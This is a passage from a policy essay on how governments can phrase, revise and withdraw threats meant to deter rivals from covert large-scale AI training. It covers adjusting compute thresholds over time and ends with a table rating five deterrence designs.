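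A president can still improvise. Officials can say that the policy hasn't changed, as they did after Biden's remarks about Taiwan, but the rival knows they work for him and may decide that the careless remark shows what he would really do.

The best correction depends on the mistake. If a leader has threatened too much, perhaps by saying that he would bomb any hidden site, his ambassador should quickly deliver the agreed text to the rival, whose forces may already be preparing. If he has sounded indifferent by saying that other countries can build what they like, he should correct himself in public, because a spokesman's correction would sound like wishful thinking. In either case it is safer to repeat the agreed text than to explain it afresh, which would give the rival a third version to interpret.

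### Revising the trigger

Suppose again that the computing needed for a given result halves every year. Four months after the government sets a limit on computing power, a rival can stay within it and train a model that would originally have needed 26 per cent more computing than the limit allows. After a year, the figure is 100 per cent. Revising the limit yearly would therefore let it become much looser in effect between revisions, but revising it every few months would leave companies unable to plan.

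The government also has to decide whether to lower or raise its computing limit over time. If it fears a particular capability, such as finding submarines, it should lower the limit as that capability takes less computing to achieve. If it fears that a rival will take the lead, it should raise the limit as the largest training runs grow, or it will soon be threatening ordinary companies. Suppose that each year the computing needed for the capability halves and the computing used in the largest runs quadruples. After two years, a limit that started at 100 would be 25 in the first case and 1,600 in the second.

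The government could publish a formula for the limit and apply it on the same date every year. A rival would then have less reason to suspect that a new limit was really about a trade dispute. The government should also say how a new limit applies to runs that have already begun, or a lawful site could be in violation overnight. Keeping the number in a technical annex would let officials change it without reopening the whole policy.

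Sometimes the trigger for a response changes without any announcement. Biden's list protected whole sectors, but by December 2021 the White House was saying that its response to ransomware depended on how severe an attack was. This was sensible, since a minor attack on a farm shouldn't cause an international crisis. But a gang or government that relied on the original list would have overestimated the risk of a minor attack on a listed sector and underestimated the risk of a severe attack elsewhere.

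### Withdrawing a statement

A government may want to withdraw a threat because it has negotiated a treaty or no longer thinks the threat makes sense. If it simply cancels the statement, the rival may conclude that hidden training is now acceptable, so replacing the statement is usually safer. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their non-proliferation obligations, even if they used chemical or biological weapons. It threatened to answer such attacks with a devastating conventional response instead, and reserved the right to adjust the promise as biotechnology advanced.

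A government could replace a threat of sabotage with a threat of sanctions, and explain that better monitoring gives it time to use them. It should tell its allies before announcing the change, and avoid announcing it just after finding a suspicious site, when any change will look like a retreat. It might also ask the rival for something in return, such as a register of large data centres.

A review date is better than an expiry date, provided the statement stays in force until the government replaces it. A rival with a ten-week training run can simply delay it until a statement expires. Private warnings are the easiest to drop, since few people know about them. A law is the hardest to drop, and a joint statement may continue to bind a government's allies after the government has lost interest.

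### Comparing the five designs

The ratings below are judgements based on the opening case. They assume the government can detect large sites fairly often but can rarely prove what is inside them.

| Design | Credibility | Room for manoeuvre | Risk of misreading | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger, unspecified response | Fair, though the rival may expect only a protest | Wide in choosing the response, narrow in deciding whether to respond | Low for the trigger, high for the penalty | Poor just below the line, good against preparing for the penalty |
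| Vague in public, precise in private | Low unless the two governments have a record of keeping private promises | Wide | Low for leaders who receive it in writing, high for companies and allies | Poor, because companies that never hear the line may cross it |
| Mild steps fixed, severe ones open | High for the mild steps, low for the severe ones | Moderate | Low at first, higher once the published steps run out | Poor against a short training run |
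| Threat paired with a promise | Fair, if the rival trusts the promise as well as the threat | Narrow, because the promise restricts export policy too | Moderate, since the rival may suspect a trick | Good with inspections, poor without them |
| Joint statement by allies | High if the main suppliers agree on the evidence, otherwise low | Narrow | Moderate, because each ally may explain it differently | Good against buying elsewhere, poor against attempts to divide the allies |
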